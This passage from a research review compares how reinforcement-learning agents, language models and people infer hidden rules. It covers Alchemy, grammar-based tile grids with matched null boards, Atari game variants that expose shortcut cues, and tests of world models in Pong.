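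As expected, the model with pairs fitted the ideal observer's moves better, and the model without pairs fitted the random heuristic's moves much better. V-MPO's results resembled the heuristic's. Although the models look only one move ahead, the test can detect knowledge of the pairs in an agent that plans further. It did so for the ideal observer, which plans to the end of the trial.

Even so, ignorance of the pairs can't explain most of V-MPO's low score. The chemistry lasts for ten trials, so a player who ignored the pairs but remembered what each colour did would soon know all six. An agent described in *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* scored 272.85, closing 92% of the gap to the ideal observer, even though it quite often used an untried colour on a stone where the colour could have no effect, after already seeing the opposite colour work. The random heuristic made this mistake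 much more often, and the ideal observer never makes it. V-MPO must have failed at something more basic, such as remembering that a colour has the same effect throughout an episode. The model comparison didn't test that regularity separately.

### Supplying the chemistry

Because their agent was weak, Wang and colleagues added different kinds of help one at a time, whereas researchers explaining a strong agent's success often remove its parts one at a time. They trained a new copy of V-MPO for each addition, so the results show what the same design could learn with help, not what the original trained network would have done if given the answer.

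In the version that gave the agent the most information, its observations included a string of ones and zeros that completely described the current chemistry. V-MPO's score in the symbolic game jumped to very near the ideal observer's, so the network could plan well enough when given the rules.

Part of this success might be memorisation. If symbolic training covered 100 million episodes, the agent met each chemistry about 600 times on average, perhaps enough to learn a good routine for each. A second version of the test, which gave the agent the ideal observer's belief state instead of the true chemistry, makes memorisation less likely. There are far more possible belief states than chemistries, and the agent has to act sensibly while several chemistries are still possible.

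Scores with the belief state were somewhat lower than with the true chemistry but much higher than without help. The agent's potion use also fell clearly between the first trial and the last, and the model with potion pairs now fitted its moves better. The change in fit shows that the agent relied on the information it received, but not that V-MPO had learned the pairs for itself, because computing the belief state already involves using the pairs to rule out chemistries.

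In the 3D game, supplying the true chemistry or the belief state also raised the score, but by much less. The researchers considered two explanations. The 3D game needs much longer sequences of actions, which might have prevented the agent from carrying out a good plan, or the agent might have been unable to connect a description of the chemistry with the stones and potions in its camera image.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers added the symbolic list of stones and potions to the 3D agent's observations, which left the action sequences as long as before. If their length were the obstacle, the score should not have changed. The list alone had not helped in the earlier test, but when the agent also had the chemistry (or the belief state), its score rose to about the level of the symbolic game and approached the ideal observer's. So V-MPO could carry out the long sequences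 but had difficulty relating the chemistry to what it saw.

### Adding prediction tasks

Supplying the chemistry gives the agent information that an ordinary player doesn't have. In the most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues instead added auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that a network learns to make alongside its main goal of collecting reward. These tasks affect the network only through training, and at test the agent plays from the normal observations.

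One group of tasks concerned simple features of the current scene. The network had to state how many stones had each size, colour, shape and brightness, which took 13 numbers, and how many potions of each colour were present, which took another six. Errors in these counts added to the training loss:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + 2.4 × stone error + 0.6 × potion error

The researchers chose the weights so that no part of the loss would dominate the changes to the network.

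In the symbolic game, the numbers to predict follow directly from the list the agent already receives, so the prediction task gives it no new information. The task also doesn't involve the effects of potions. Yet adding this task alone brought V-MPO's score close to the ideal observer's. The agent's potion use fell over the episode, as did the number of chemistries consistent with its moves. Of all the experiments Wang and colleagues ran on either version of the game, this was the only one in which V-MPO played well without privileged information at test.

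The feature tasks also improved the scores in the 3D game. Combined with the true chemistry or the belief state, they produced the best results so far in the full 3D version. Adding the symbolic list made little further difference. This fits the earlier finding that the 3D agent had trouble relating the chemistry to its camera image. However, the 3D agent received extra help in training, because the correct counts came from the game's internal records and not from the image.

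Another auxiliary task trained the network to predict the chemistry as 28 numbers. Twelve of them encoded which edges of the cube exist, and the others encoded how appearances and potion colours match the cube. This way of teaching latent-state inference had a precedent in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (2019), which proposed an agent with a separate network that estimates the belief state. That network trains on the true description of each task, which the designer of the training tasks can supply.

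In Alchemy, training agents to predict the chemistry helped less than training them to count features. The agents that predicted the chemistry learned more slowly, and their results varied more between copies. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting the chemistry may be as hard as playing the game well, whereas feature counts are easy to learn and still useful. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

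### What the experiments locate, and what they leave open

The network was capable of playing well, because the same design, trained on the same observations and rewards, came close to the ideal observer when feature prediction was added. V-MPO could also act well when the researchers gave it the chemistry or a belief state. But when it trained on reward alone, it did not learn to infer the chemistry and act on it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a failure of structure learning and latent-state inference.

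The feature-prediction result complicates that description. The auxiliary task taught the agent nothing about chemistry, so the agent must have learned from reward to infer and use the chemistry once its representation of the stones and potions had improved. The original agent may therefore have failed to infer the rules because it represented these objects poorly. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares agents trained on reward alone with the same agents plus prediction modules, and similarly suggests that training on reward alone may produce weak representations. In the work by Saha and colleagues, a stone's value is just another feature to predict, so the work doesn't address what an agent learns from reward.

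The way symbolic Alchemy numbers its potions offers a more specific explanation. The agent chooses a potion by picking one of twelve numbered slots, not by colour, and the colours in the slots change from trial to trial. Slot 2 might hold a pink potion in one trial and an orange one in the next, so the same action has different effects within one episode. To use what it knows about green potions, the agent must first find a slot that contains one.

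*How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* tested this explanation with a much smaller agent, trained on a single graphics card. The agent combined a recurrent network with an episodic memory, which stored its earlier moves and their results. In the recoded version of the game, the agent saw how many potions of each colour were left and chose a colour, and the program then picked a suitable potion. This reduced the number of possible actions from 40 to 22. Each memory entry recorded the potion's colour and how the stone changed, instead of the full observation and the action number. The agent's developers then restored the standard format piece by piece.

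| Potions in the observation | Potion chosen by | Memory entries | Score | Score with an empty episodic memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count per colour | Colour | Recoded | 272.85 | 168.88 |
| Listed by slot | Colour | Recoded | 243.83 | 171.59 |
| Listed by slot | Slot | Recoded | 156.34 | 156.70 |
| Listed by slot | Slot | Standard | 158.91 | 153.40 |

The agent's score dropped most, by about 87 points, when it had to choose by slot. It then scored almost the same as V-MPO, although the two agents differ greatly in size and training method. The last column shows how the same trained agents scored when their episodic memory was kept empty during the test. This lowered the best agent's score by more than 100 points but made no difference to the agent that chose by slot and had recoded memory entries. That agent did not use the relevant evidence, even though its memory normally held it in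 a convenient form.

These results make it plausible that slots were a large part of V-MPO's problem in the symbolic game. They fit the feature-prediction result, since one of the auxiliary tasks was to state the number of potions of each colour, which is the same information that the recoded observation supplies. Slots could also make it difficult to learn from reward. To use green potions well, an agent must be able to find them and know what green does. If neither skill increases reward without the other, small improvements in either one go unrewarded, and training may settle on a habit that needs neither.

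But having to choose by slot doesn't always stop V-MPO from doing well, because it chose that way in every symbolic experiment, including those in which it approached the ideal observer. Slots also can't explain the 3D scores, because in that version the agent chooses a potion by walking up to it, and it did no better, even with the symbolic list in its observations. An explanation that covers both versions has to be more general. Perhaps reward alone didn't teach V-MPO to connect a potion's colour with the action that would use it.

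Too little exploration during training is another possible cause. The entropy measurements show that V-MPO's moves within an episode revealed enough about the chemistry, but not that the agent tried enough different ways of playing during training to discover that this information was worth using. The developers of the smaller agent had added penalties for wasteful moves, such as 0.2 points for a potion that had no effect. Without these penalties, the recoded agent scored 236.06 instead of 272.85, and the developers concluded that limited exploration was holding it back. That agent still closed 65% of the gap to the ideal observer, so in this case the format of the actions mattered more than the penalties.

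Limited memory could also make an agent ignore what it saw in earlier trials. *METTA* (2026) reports that two other meta-RL agents made poor use of what they had found on earlier attempts in a maze task with rare rewards. It attributes this to one agent's limited memory over long stretches of experience and the other's short window of past experience. Limited memory probably does not explain V-MPO's symbolic score, because a symbolic episode has only 200 steps and V-MPO adapted over the episode with the same memory when it trained with feature prediction. It remains a possible explanation in 3D, where an episode has 4,500 decisions. The agents that approached the ideal observer in 3D were given the chemistry or the belief state at every step, so they did not need to remember what earlier potions had done.

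## Tile grids with and without rules: people and agents compared

Alchemy's reference scores all come from programs, but Kumar and colleagues compared trained agents with people. Their game has hidden rules simple enough that people can play well without training. They also made a second set of boards that have similar statistics to the first but don't follow the rules. Players who rely on the rules should do worse on the second set, while players who rely on the statistics should do about as well on both.

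### Chains, trees and loops

The game takes place on a 7-by-7 grid of covered tiles, with one red tile showing at the start. Each click uncovers a tile, which is either red or blue. The episode ends when the player has found every red tile. The score is the number of blue tiles uncovered, so lower is better.

A grammar, meaning a small set of rules that the game applies repeatedly, places the red tiles. The game picks one of three forms at random and grows it from the tile that is showing:

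- A chain gains one red tile on each side of the start tile, either horizontally or vertically. Every further step adds one tile at each end.
- A tree gains two red tiles at right angles to each other. Every further step does the same from one of the newest tiles, and no 2-by-2 square may become entirely red.
- A loop begins as a red 2-by-2 square, and every further step adds another such square beside it.

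After each step, growth stops with probability 0.5. It also stops if the next step would leave the grid.

Knowing the rules can help a lot. Suppose a player knows that the board is a chain and has found three red tiles in a row, with the start tile in the middle. If the game hasn't ended, more red tiles remain, and because chains grow at both ends at once, the next tile at each end must be red. The same reasoning applies at five tiles, so the player can finish the board without another mistake. A player who knows only that red tiles tend to touch each other has up to eight covered neighbours to choose from, and only two of them are red.

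The agent sees the whole board, including every tile uncovered so far. Unlike in Alchemy, a player can work out everything from the current view, so limited memory can't explain a poor result.

### How to make boards without the rules

Red tiles scattered at random would be a poor control, because they would no longer tend to touch each other and the game would be harder for everyone. Kumar and colleagues wanted to keep such tendencies and remove only the rules. They made their control boards, which they call null boards, in three steps:

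1. They trained a small network, with three layers of 49 units, on every board the grammar can produce. Each time, they hid one tile at random and trained the network to reproduce the full board. The network thereby learned to estimate how likely a tile is to be red, given the other 48.
2. They began a new board by colouring every tile red or blue with equal probability. They then hid one tile, took the network's estimate of the probability that it was red, and coloured it red with that probability.
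3. They did the same for all 49 tiles in a random order and repeated the whole pass 20 times. The result, after 980 updates, was one null board.

The second and third steps are an example of Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw from a complicated distribution by redrawing one variable at a time. With exact probabilities, Gibbs sampling would normally reproduce the distribution of the rule-based boards. The null boards differ from the rule-based ones because the network's probabilities are only approximate, especially for the jumbled starting boards, which look nothing like the training examples. Kumar and colleagues report a training accuracy of about 99% for the network. If that figure counts all 49 tiles, it is only slightly better than the 98% the network would get by copying the 48 visible tiles.

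To check the match, the researchers compared the two sets on three measures borrowed from the Ising model, a physicist's model of magnets on a grid:

- order 0: the number of red tiles minus the number of blue tiles
- order 1: the number of neighbouring pairs with matching colours minus the number without
- order 2: the same difference for triples, made up of a tile, its neighbour and that neighbour's neighbour

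The two sets did not differ significantly on any of the three measures, but all three are local. For example, a straight line of five red tiles and a line of five with a bend in it have identical values at orders 0 and 1 if neither touches the edge of the grid. The match therefore covers the number of red tiles and how they cluster, but it is little evidence that the overall shapes are similar.

### Opposite results for people and agents

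Each agent was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 120 memory units. Kumar and colleagues trained some agents on rule-based boards and others on null boards, each for a million episodes, and tuned the training settings separately for each type of board. They tested every agent on new boards of the type it had trained on.

They also recruited 50 people online and assigned 25 to each set. Each person played 24 of the test boards with no training. The points on the screen had no cash value, but players had to find every red tile to move on, so careless clicking slowed them down.

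People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the rule-based boards than on the null boards, while the agents uncovered more. People improved over the 24 boards in both groups, but improved more on the rule-based ones.

The researchers then compared the first and second halves of each episode. A player who works out the form and then follows it should make most mistakes early. On rule-based boards, people chose red tiles more often in the second half, while the agents' success rate fell slightly. On null boards, the agents improved in the second half and people did not. Every episode ends with a red tile, which raises the second-half rate a little for any player, so the contrast between people and agents is more informative than a rise alone.

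Some null boards happen to be ones the grammar could have made. People did much better on these than on the other null boards, but the agents showed no significant difference. This is some of the study's best evidence, because the same network made both kinds of null board and the same people played them.

The agents' overall results were poor in one respect. Kumar and colleagues wrote a structure-blind heuristic that picks a known red tile at random and clicks one of its covered neighbours. They ran it 1,000 times on each test board and expressed every player's result relative to it:

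z = (player's blue tiles − heuristic's average) / heuristic's standard deviation

People did better than the heuristic, but the agents did worse, even after a million episodes. The agents may have struggled because the network received the grid as a plain list of tiles and had to learn which ones were neighbours. The researchers therefore replaced its first layer with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position on the grid and so favours local patterns.

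The convolutional agent beat the heuristic. It also beat people on null boards but still lost to them on rule-based boards, where knowing the rules helps. Psychologists call this crossover a double dissociation, and it rules out the simplest explanation of the original result, that the agents were just worse players.

### Why a held-out test would have missed this

The agents did reasonably well on unseen rule-based boards, but those boards have the same statistics as the training boards, so an agent that learned only the statistics would also do well on them. The null boards work as a performance probe because they keep many of the statistics and drop the rules. Alchemy's model comparison, which tested whether V-MPO's moves reflected the potion pairs, had a similar purpose but required a model of each kind of player, while the null boards require only a second set of tasks.

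The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the two sets being well matched. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate agent on each set, so their main result shows which set the agents learned to play better. Null boards might be easier for reasons unrelated to rules. The study has no equivalent of Alchemy's ideal observer, so it is unclear how well a perfect player would do on each set. The human results show that null boards are not easier for everyone, but people and networks may find different things easy. In addition, a network made the null boards, and its errors may produce patterns that other networks learn easily.

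Prior experience could also explain the human results. People have seen straight lines and branching shapes all their lives, while the agents started with no experience. People may therefore have gained their advantage on rule-based boards by guessing at familiar shapes, without inferring the grammar. This possibility weakens any claim about how people learn within the experiment, but not the finding that the agents failed to acquire a similar advantage from a million episodes of practice.

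The networks were also tiny by current standards, and Kumar and colleagues draw a limited conclusion from them. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Meta-learning is a way to acquire such biases, but the meta-learner also has its own "meta-inductive bias", which affects the strategies it tends to find. Kumar and colleagues write that "our point is not that this inductive bias cannot be meta-learned", only that a standard architecture favoured statistical patterns over rules in this case. They suggest that other architectures might favour rules, and so might a simple one with much richer training. Their convolutional agent supports the idea that architecture matters, since changing one layer greatly improved its play, but the change did not give it people's advantage on rule-based boards.

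### Eight rules and three more architectures

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment that dealt with several of these objections. It used eight rules instead of a mixture of three forms. One rule copies a random 3-by-3 pattern to another part of the grid, and another reflects a shape across a line. The others produce rectangles, closed loops, trees, crosses, pyramids and zigzags. The researchers made null boards for each rule in the same way as before and called them "task metamers", after colours that look identical but are different mixtures of light. The null boards matched the local statistics of the rule-based boards, except at the higher orders for pyramids and symmetry.

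The study had 800 human players, 50 for each rule and 50 for each set of metamers. On average, people again did better on the rule-based boards and agents did better on the metamers. People beat the agents on the rule-based boards for every rule except crosses. The agents beat people on seven of the eight sets of metamers, but their lead across all eight combined was not statistically significant.

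Some rules were exceptions to this pattern. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on the matching metamers, perhaps because symmetry is hard to notice when most of the board is covered. The agents did better on real rectangles and crosses than on the metamers. The same network benefited from some rules and not others, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to learn rules.

People and the agent also made different choices on half-finished boards. On a symmetrical board, the agent tended to click a tile that the symmetry guaranteed was blue, while most people clicked one that it guaranteed was red. On a board with a copied pattern, five of ten people clicked a tile that had to be red, and the agent clicked nowhere near the copy. These examples illustrate the difference, but the researchers took them from rules on which agents had done especially badly compared with the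 metamers.

A more demanding test used agents trained only on rule-based boards. An agent that relied on the rule should do worse on metamers, which it had never encountered, but for some rules the agents did as well or better on them. The journal version, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), adds an agent trained on all eight rules at once, which did at least as well on the metamers for seven of the eight. These results avoid the problem of comparing agents with different training, but metamers may still be easier for networks in general, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

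Three other designs also did better on the metamers on average. One added an episodic memory to the LSTM, one was a transformer, and one compared every pair of tiles for similarity, which was intended to help it learn relations. Each trained for eight million episodes, four times as many as the LSTM, but the LSTM usually outperformed all three. The bias is therefore not limited to recurrent networks, though all four designs were small and learned from reward on this one game.

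### Teaching agents what people find simple

If the bias depends on the architecture and training, the right kind of training might change it. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tried to change it using smaller, 4-by-4 boards. They collected boards from people by Gibbs sampling instead of writing the rules themselves. Each participant saw a board with one tile hidden and chose its colour so that the board would be "generated by a very simple rule". The next participant received the updated board with a different tile hidden. The boards that came up most often reflect what people expect a simple pattern to look like. A network then produced matching control boards.

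An agent trained on the human-made boards did better on the control boards, which it had never seen, than on new human-made ones, while people did better on the human-made boards. This repeated the original finding with a different training algorithm.

The researchers then added an auxiliary task, as Wang and colleagues had done in Alchemy. The network had to predict a list of numbers that summarised the hidden board. For some agents, the numbers came from descriptions that people had written, which often mention lines, letters or shapes. For others, they came from automatic descriptions that list the row and column of every red tile.

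Two more versions used DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs. Here it wrote instructions for a pen that moves around the grid and draws the pattern. With library learning, DreamCoder can turn a frequently used sequence of instructions into a single command, such as one that draws a U shape. In a final version, the agent predicted the colours of all the tiles.

| What the agent also predicted | Set on which it did better |
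|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards |
| The colour of every tile | No significant difference |
| Automatic descriptions | Control boards |
| People's descriptions | Human-made boards |
| Programs without library learning | No significant difference |
| Programs with library learning | Human-made boards |

Only people's descriptions and the programs with library learning gave agents the human pattern. The agent trained with people's descriptions also scored highest of all the agents on human-made boards, but it did worse on control boards than the agent with no extra task. The extra task therefore changed which boards the agent was good at rather than improving its play on both kinds.

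Kumar and colleagues attribute the effect to abstraction. People's descriptions are usually shorter than the automatic descriptions of the same boards because people use concepts that cover many tiles at once. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder could add commands. The researchers found no significant relationship when it could not add them.

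In Alchemy, by contrast, simple feature counts were enough to bring V-MPO close to the ideal observer. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Alchemy has known rules and a score that rewards using them, whereas the human-made boards have no single known rule. Doing well on those boards shows that an agent has acquired expectations like people's, which is weaker evidence of structure learning than inferring a rule that is known to exist.

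### Later transformers and language models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the matched-board comparison with a large pretrained model, but related work supports the view that the bias depends on design and training. In *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023), a network designed to favor relations between its inputs reached human performance on one geometry task. On another, it showed the human pattern only after training based on geometric features. *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Campbell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that large pretrained models process shapes more like humans do than earlier work with neural networks had suggested.

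Variety in the training tasks also matters. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes two results with transformers. Lake and Baroni trained one on many small artificial grammars, and it learned to combine familiar parts in new ways, with errors and preferences much like people's. Kawata and colleagues found that transformers trained on varied data learned a general way to look up content, while those trained on less varied data relied on a shortcut based on position. A single grammar with three forms offers little variety by comparison.

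The closest recent comparison on a tile game uses Battleship, in which players search an 8-by-8 grid for hidden ships. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) let players fire at a tile or ask a partner a yes-or-no question about the board. Among the language models, Llama 4 Scout was only slightly better than random play, while GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average of 42 people. The researchers then gave Llama 4 Scout a program that keeps a sample of the boards still possible, weighted by probability, and uses it to choose questions and shots. Its win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. As with V-MPO in Alchemy, a weak player became a strong one when given an explicit belief state. But Battleship has no matched null boards, so we cannot tell from GPT-5's score what it relied on.

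Some newer agents explicitly look for hidden rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares college students with language-model agents in unfamiliar games. In one game, successful agents wrote programs to infer the hidden rules and then checked the programs' predictions. The students changed strategy more often than the agents. After a poor episode, students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

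In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked solvers for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the answer. Each of the 480 puzzles shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model, given the grids as numbers and allowed to run code, solved 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people.

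In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the colours that appeared least often and returned the one with the second-smallest code number. The answer was correct, but the code numbers were arbitrary labels, so its rule would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

A model may use a different rule from the one it states, but Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked. Their comparison with people is less reliable. People saw coloured pictures, which have no code numbers to exploit, and for about 19% of their correct answers they gave either no rule or one too unclear to classify.

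## Atari agents on easier versions of their own games

Kumar and colleagues could make control boards because they had written the rules of the tile game. But many of the best-known results in deep reinforcement learning come from games that professional developers designed for people. The Arcade Learning Environment, the field's most widely used benchmark, runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Researchers have no method for making a game that matches the statistics of Ms. Pac-Man but lacks its rules, but they can change one feature of a game that an agent already plays well and see whether the agent still plays well.

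When a game is made harder, for example by speeding up the enemies, even a player who understands it perfectly will lose points, so a lower score is poor evidence that an agent misunderstood the original. A player who relies on what matters in the game should do at least as well on an easier version, so a drop there suggests that the agent depended on something the change removed.

This reasoning depends on the old way of playing still working. A player who keeps the old strategy can do worse on a variant that is easier for players willing to change theirs.

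### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. To return the ball, the agent has to move its paddle to where the ball will be.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built an agent whose decisions a person can read. It takes a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of simple tests on those numbers. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

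The built-in opponent's paddle works as a shortcut because it follows the ball up and down with only a small delay. The correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 0.99. The paddle may even be a more reliable cue than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

To see whether ordinary networks did the same, the researchers hid the opponent's paddle from agents that had trained on the screen image for 20 million frames. The opponent kept playing, and the ball and the agent's own paddle stayed visible. These agents and the readable agent all fell to the level of random play. The altered game was still playable, however. When the researchers removed the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects and retrained the agent, it learned to play both versions by hitting steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching.

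*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised suspicions of the problem that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues call previously unknown. For the 2021 paper, researchers trained agents in their own copy of Pong against two programmed opponents. One followed the ball constantly, as the Atari opponent does, and the other followed it only when it was approaching. Agents did significantly better against the constant follower, which should if anything be harder to beat. The researchers suspected that these agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of the ball's position and would generalise poorly.

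Saliency maps, a common tool for inspecting networks, mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. They did not reveal the shortcut. For the Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a competent player. But a map shows only where the influential pixels are. It would also highlight the ball if the network mostly followed the opponent's paddle and used the ball for small corrections.

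Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already found, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, that the explanations researchers drew from these maps were often subjective and impossible to refute. They turned such explanations into hypotheses about what would happen if the game were different, and tested these on Atari games with three types of map. They concluded that the maps are better suited to exploration than to explanation. In Pong, too, researchers had to change the game to show what the agents relied on.

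### Games edited through their memory

The suite *HackAtari* (2024) makes such changes in many games. While the emulator runs the original program, HackAtari overwrites some of the values in the console's working memory, such as the positions of objects. In one version of Pong, the "lazy" opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its paddle gives no information while the ball is travelling towards the agent. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, one variant stops all the cars. A Space Invaders variant shifts the shields that protect the player. Other variants change only colours.

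In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used the suite to compare agents with people. They trained agents on the original games for 200 million frames (about 926 hours of play at 60 frames per second), then froze the weights and tested the agents on the variants. Some agents played from the screen image, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, the system that had scored slightly below the random heuristic in Alchemy. Others were object-centric, meaning their input described the objects on the screen.

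Atari scores have very different scales, so researchers usually convert them:

normalised score = (agent's score − random player's score) / (human score − random player's score)

Random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. The study also measured each agent's gain or loss on the variant relative to its performance on the original game.

IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games, but its average across the variants stayed above human level. This is possible because agents often start far above human level. For example, an agent that scores four times the human level and loses 60% of its performance still scores 1.6 times the human level. The other agents that played from the image lost more performance than IMPALA.

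Object-centric agents coped well with colour changes but not with most changes to gameplay. An agent can therefore receive the objects directly and still rely on the wrong relations between them, as the readable Pong agent did. V-MPO also scored no better in Alchemy when it received the stones and potions as a list.

People improved on most of the altered games, but their scores dropped on Ms. Pac-Man. The label "easier" is the researchers' judgment until players confirm it. If people also do worse on a variant, an agent's drop there is little evidence that it relies on shortcuts.

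The paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places, and the number of variants as 30 and 32. These differences are too small to change the overall findings, but they make it hard to know how many people each average includes.

The raw scores for Pong also complicate the comparison between people and agents. With the lazy opponent, IMPALA's average score fell from 9 to 6, while people's rose from −15 to −12. The changes were in opposite directions, as the shortcut explanation predicts, but each was only three points. Measured from the lowest possible score of −21, IMPALA lost a tenth of its performance, and it was still 18 points ahead of the people. Its play can't have depended heavily on the opponent's movements, so not every Pong agent has to learn the shortcut. The agents in the earlier Pong study had trained on a tenth as many frames with other algorithms,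 and they faced a hidden paddle as well as a lazy one. Any of these differences could explain why their results differed from IMPALA's.

### A suite with rewritten rules

HackAtari can alter only what the game keeps in working memory, and in practice it mostly switches things off. In the platform game Kangaroo, it can stop the monkeys from appearing but cannot move the ladders, because the game does not keep their positions in working memory. To remove this limit, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch in *JAXtari*. In these versions, researchers can move the ladders, redraw the characters or turn a bonus into a penalty.

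The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on altered versions with no further training. Scores fell for most combinations of game and change, including simplifications, and rarely improved. In several games, changing only the objects' appearance was enough to lower the score. The study extends the earlier HackAtari result, which three of the same researchers, Delfosse, Blüml and Kersting, had also worked on. The study does show that the drops are not a side effect of overwriting an old console's memory.

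The rewritten games also run fast enough that a researcher who suspects a shortcut can train an agent, alter the game and test the agent in one working session. The new versions run thousands of copies of a game on one GPU, whereas the old emulator runs on CPUs. An agent can complete 100 million steps in under an hour when it receives images, or in under 17 minutes when it receives a list of objects.

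### Other reasons for a lower score

The HackAtari study tested people and agents under different conditions. The people had 15 minutes on each variant and instructions that could describe what had changed, such as "All cars are stopped". The agents got no notice and could not learn, because their weights were frozen. This difference matters because people learn these games quickly. Tsividis, Gershman and colleagues (2017) reported that people can learn to play Atari games well within minutes, whereas the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours.

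A person can learn a good deal about a variant from scratch in fifteen minutes, so some of the human improvement may come from practice. A fairer comparison would use people's first attempts without the notice, or let the agents continue training. The agents' drops do not depend on this comparison, since the study measured each agent against its own earlier performance. But practice also makes the human scores weaker evidence that the variants are easier, because people might improve on a variant that is no easier than the original.

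Some variants also remove a source of points. The aim of Kangaroo is to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues had found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more in total, so agents tend to stay there and fight. Without the monkeys, an agent that does this has few other ways to score. A variant of the submarine game Seaquest similarly removes enemies that agents had been earning points from.

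Punching monkeys earned the agent points, so it is not a shortcut in the sense used here. The lower score without monkeys shows that the agent never learned to climb, but the original reward gave it little reason to. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the baby, their readable agent completed the level. The drop in Kangaroo is therefore evidence of a narrow policy, and partly of a reward that did not match the game's stated aim. It is much weaker evidence than the drop in Pong that the agent relied on the wrong cue.

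Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes it hard to compare scores before and after. They recommend that researchers separately report changes to appearance, to how objects behave and to rewards, and keep simplifications apart from harder variants.

Unfamiliar input can also break a policy that used the right information. A network that has only seen red cars may compute a red car's position correctly but get a blue car's position wrong, and a sound policy would then act on the wrong position. The rewritten games are an example. Their developers report that an agent trained in one version of an Atari game can't play directly in another because of small differences in implementation, even though the rules are meant to be the same.

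*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test that could help to separate these explanations. In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock out bricks, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks in one condition. In another, they changed the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, so that a similar number of pixels changed. If a network does worse on any new image, its performance should drop about equally in both conditions, but if it depends on the bricks, its performance should drop more when they change.

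Object-centric agents provide another partial control. They receive a stopped car as an ordinary position that doesn't change, so a strange-looking image can't explain why their performance drops on gameplay variants, although they may never have encountered that combination of positions in training. The lazy opponent in Pong is a good test for a similar reason. Every object looks the same as before, and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is gone.

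### Agents that learn to predict the game

The agents in these studies learned without a model of the game. An agent that learns how the ball moves might seem less likely to need the opponent's paddle as a cue. Some other agents train a world model, a network that predicts what will appear on the screen from past images and actions. They alternate between playing the real game, improving the model, and practising on sequences the model generates.

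Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, examined the models inside five agents of this kind. They kept the game unchanged and asked whether each model had captured it well enough for someone else to use the model.

To find out, the researchers let a separate Pong player, trained in the real game, play inside each frozen model. The ball disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle vanished, or the game stopped responding to the player's actions. The same models had produced consistent images when the agents' own policies were in control. Each model apparently worked well only in the situations its own agent usually encountered.

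The researchers then used the original agent's learning method to train a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, and tested that policy in the real game. The table compares each new policy's average score with the full agent's.

| Agent | Full agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
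| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five agents play Pong very well, yet no new policy trained with any of the agents' models learned to win. These figures come from one training run per agent, but the pattern held when Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND, which would have taken too much computation. For each of the other four agents, the new policies did worse than the full agent in at least 22 of the games.

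One possible explanation is that the model only has to be accurate for the way the agent currently plays. As the agent changes, new experience from the real game keeps correcting the model. A new policy starts with clumsy play, which the finished model was rarely trained on, and the model's errors are no longer corrected. To test this, the researchers froze the models partway through training while the agents kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER was affected less, but Simulus was not harmed and STORM showed no consistent pattern. The explanation therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

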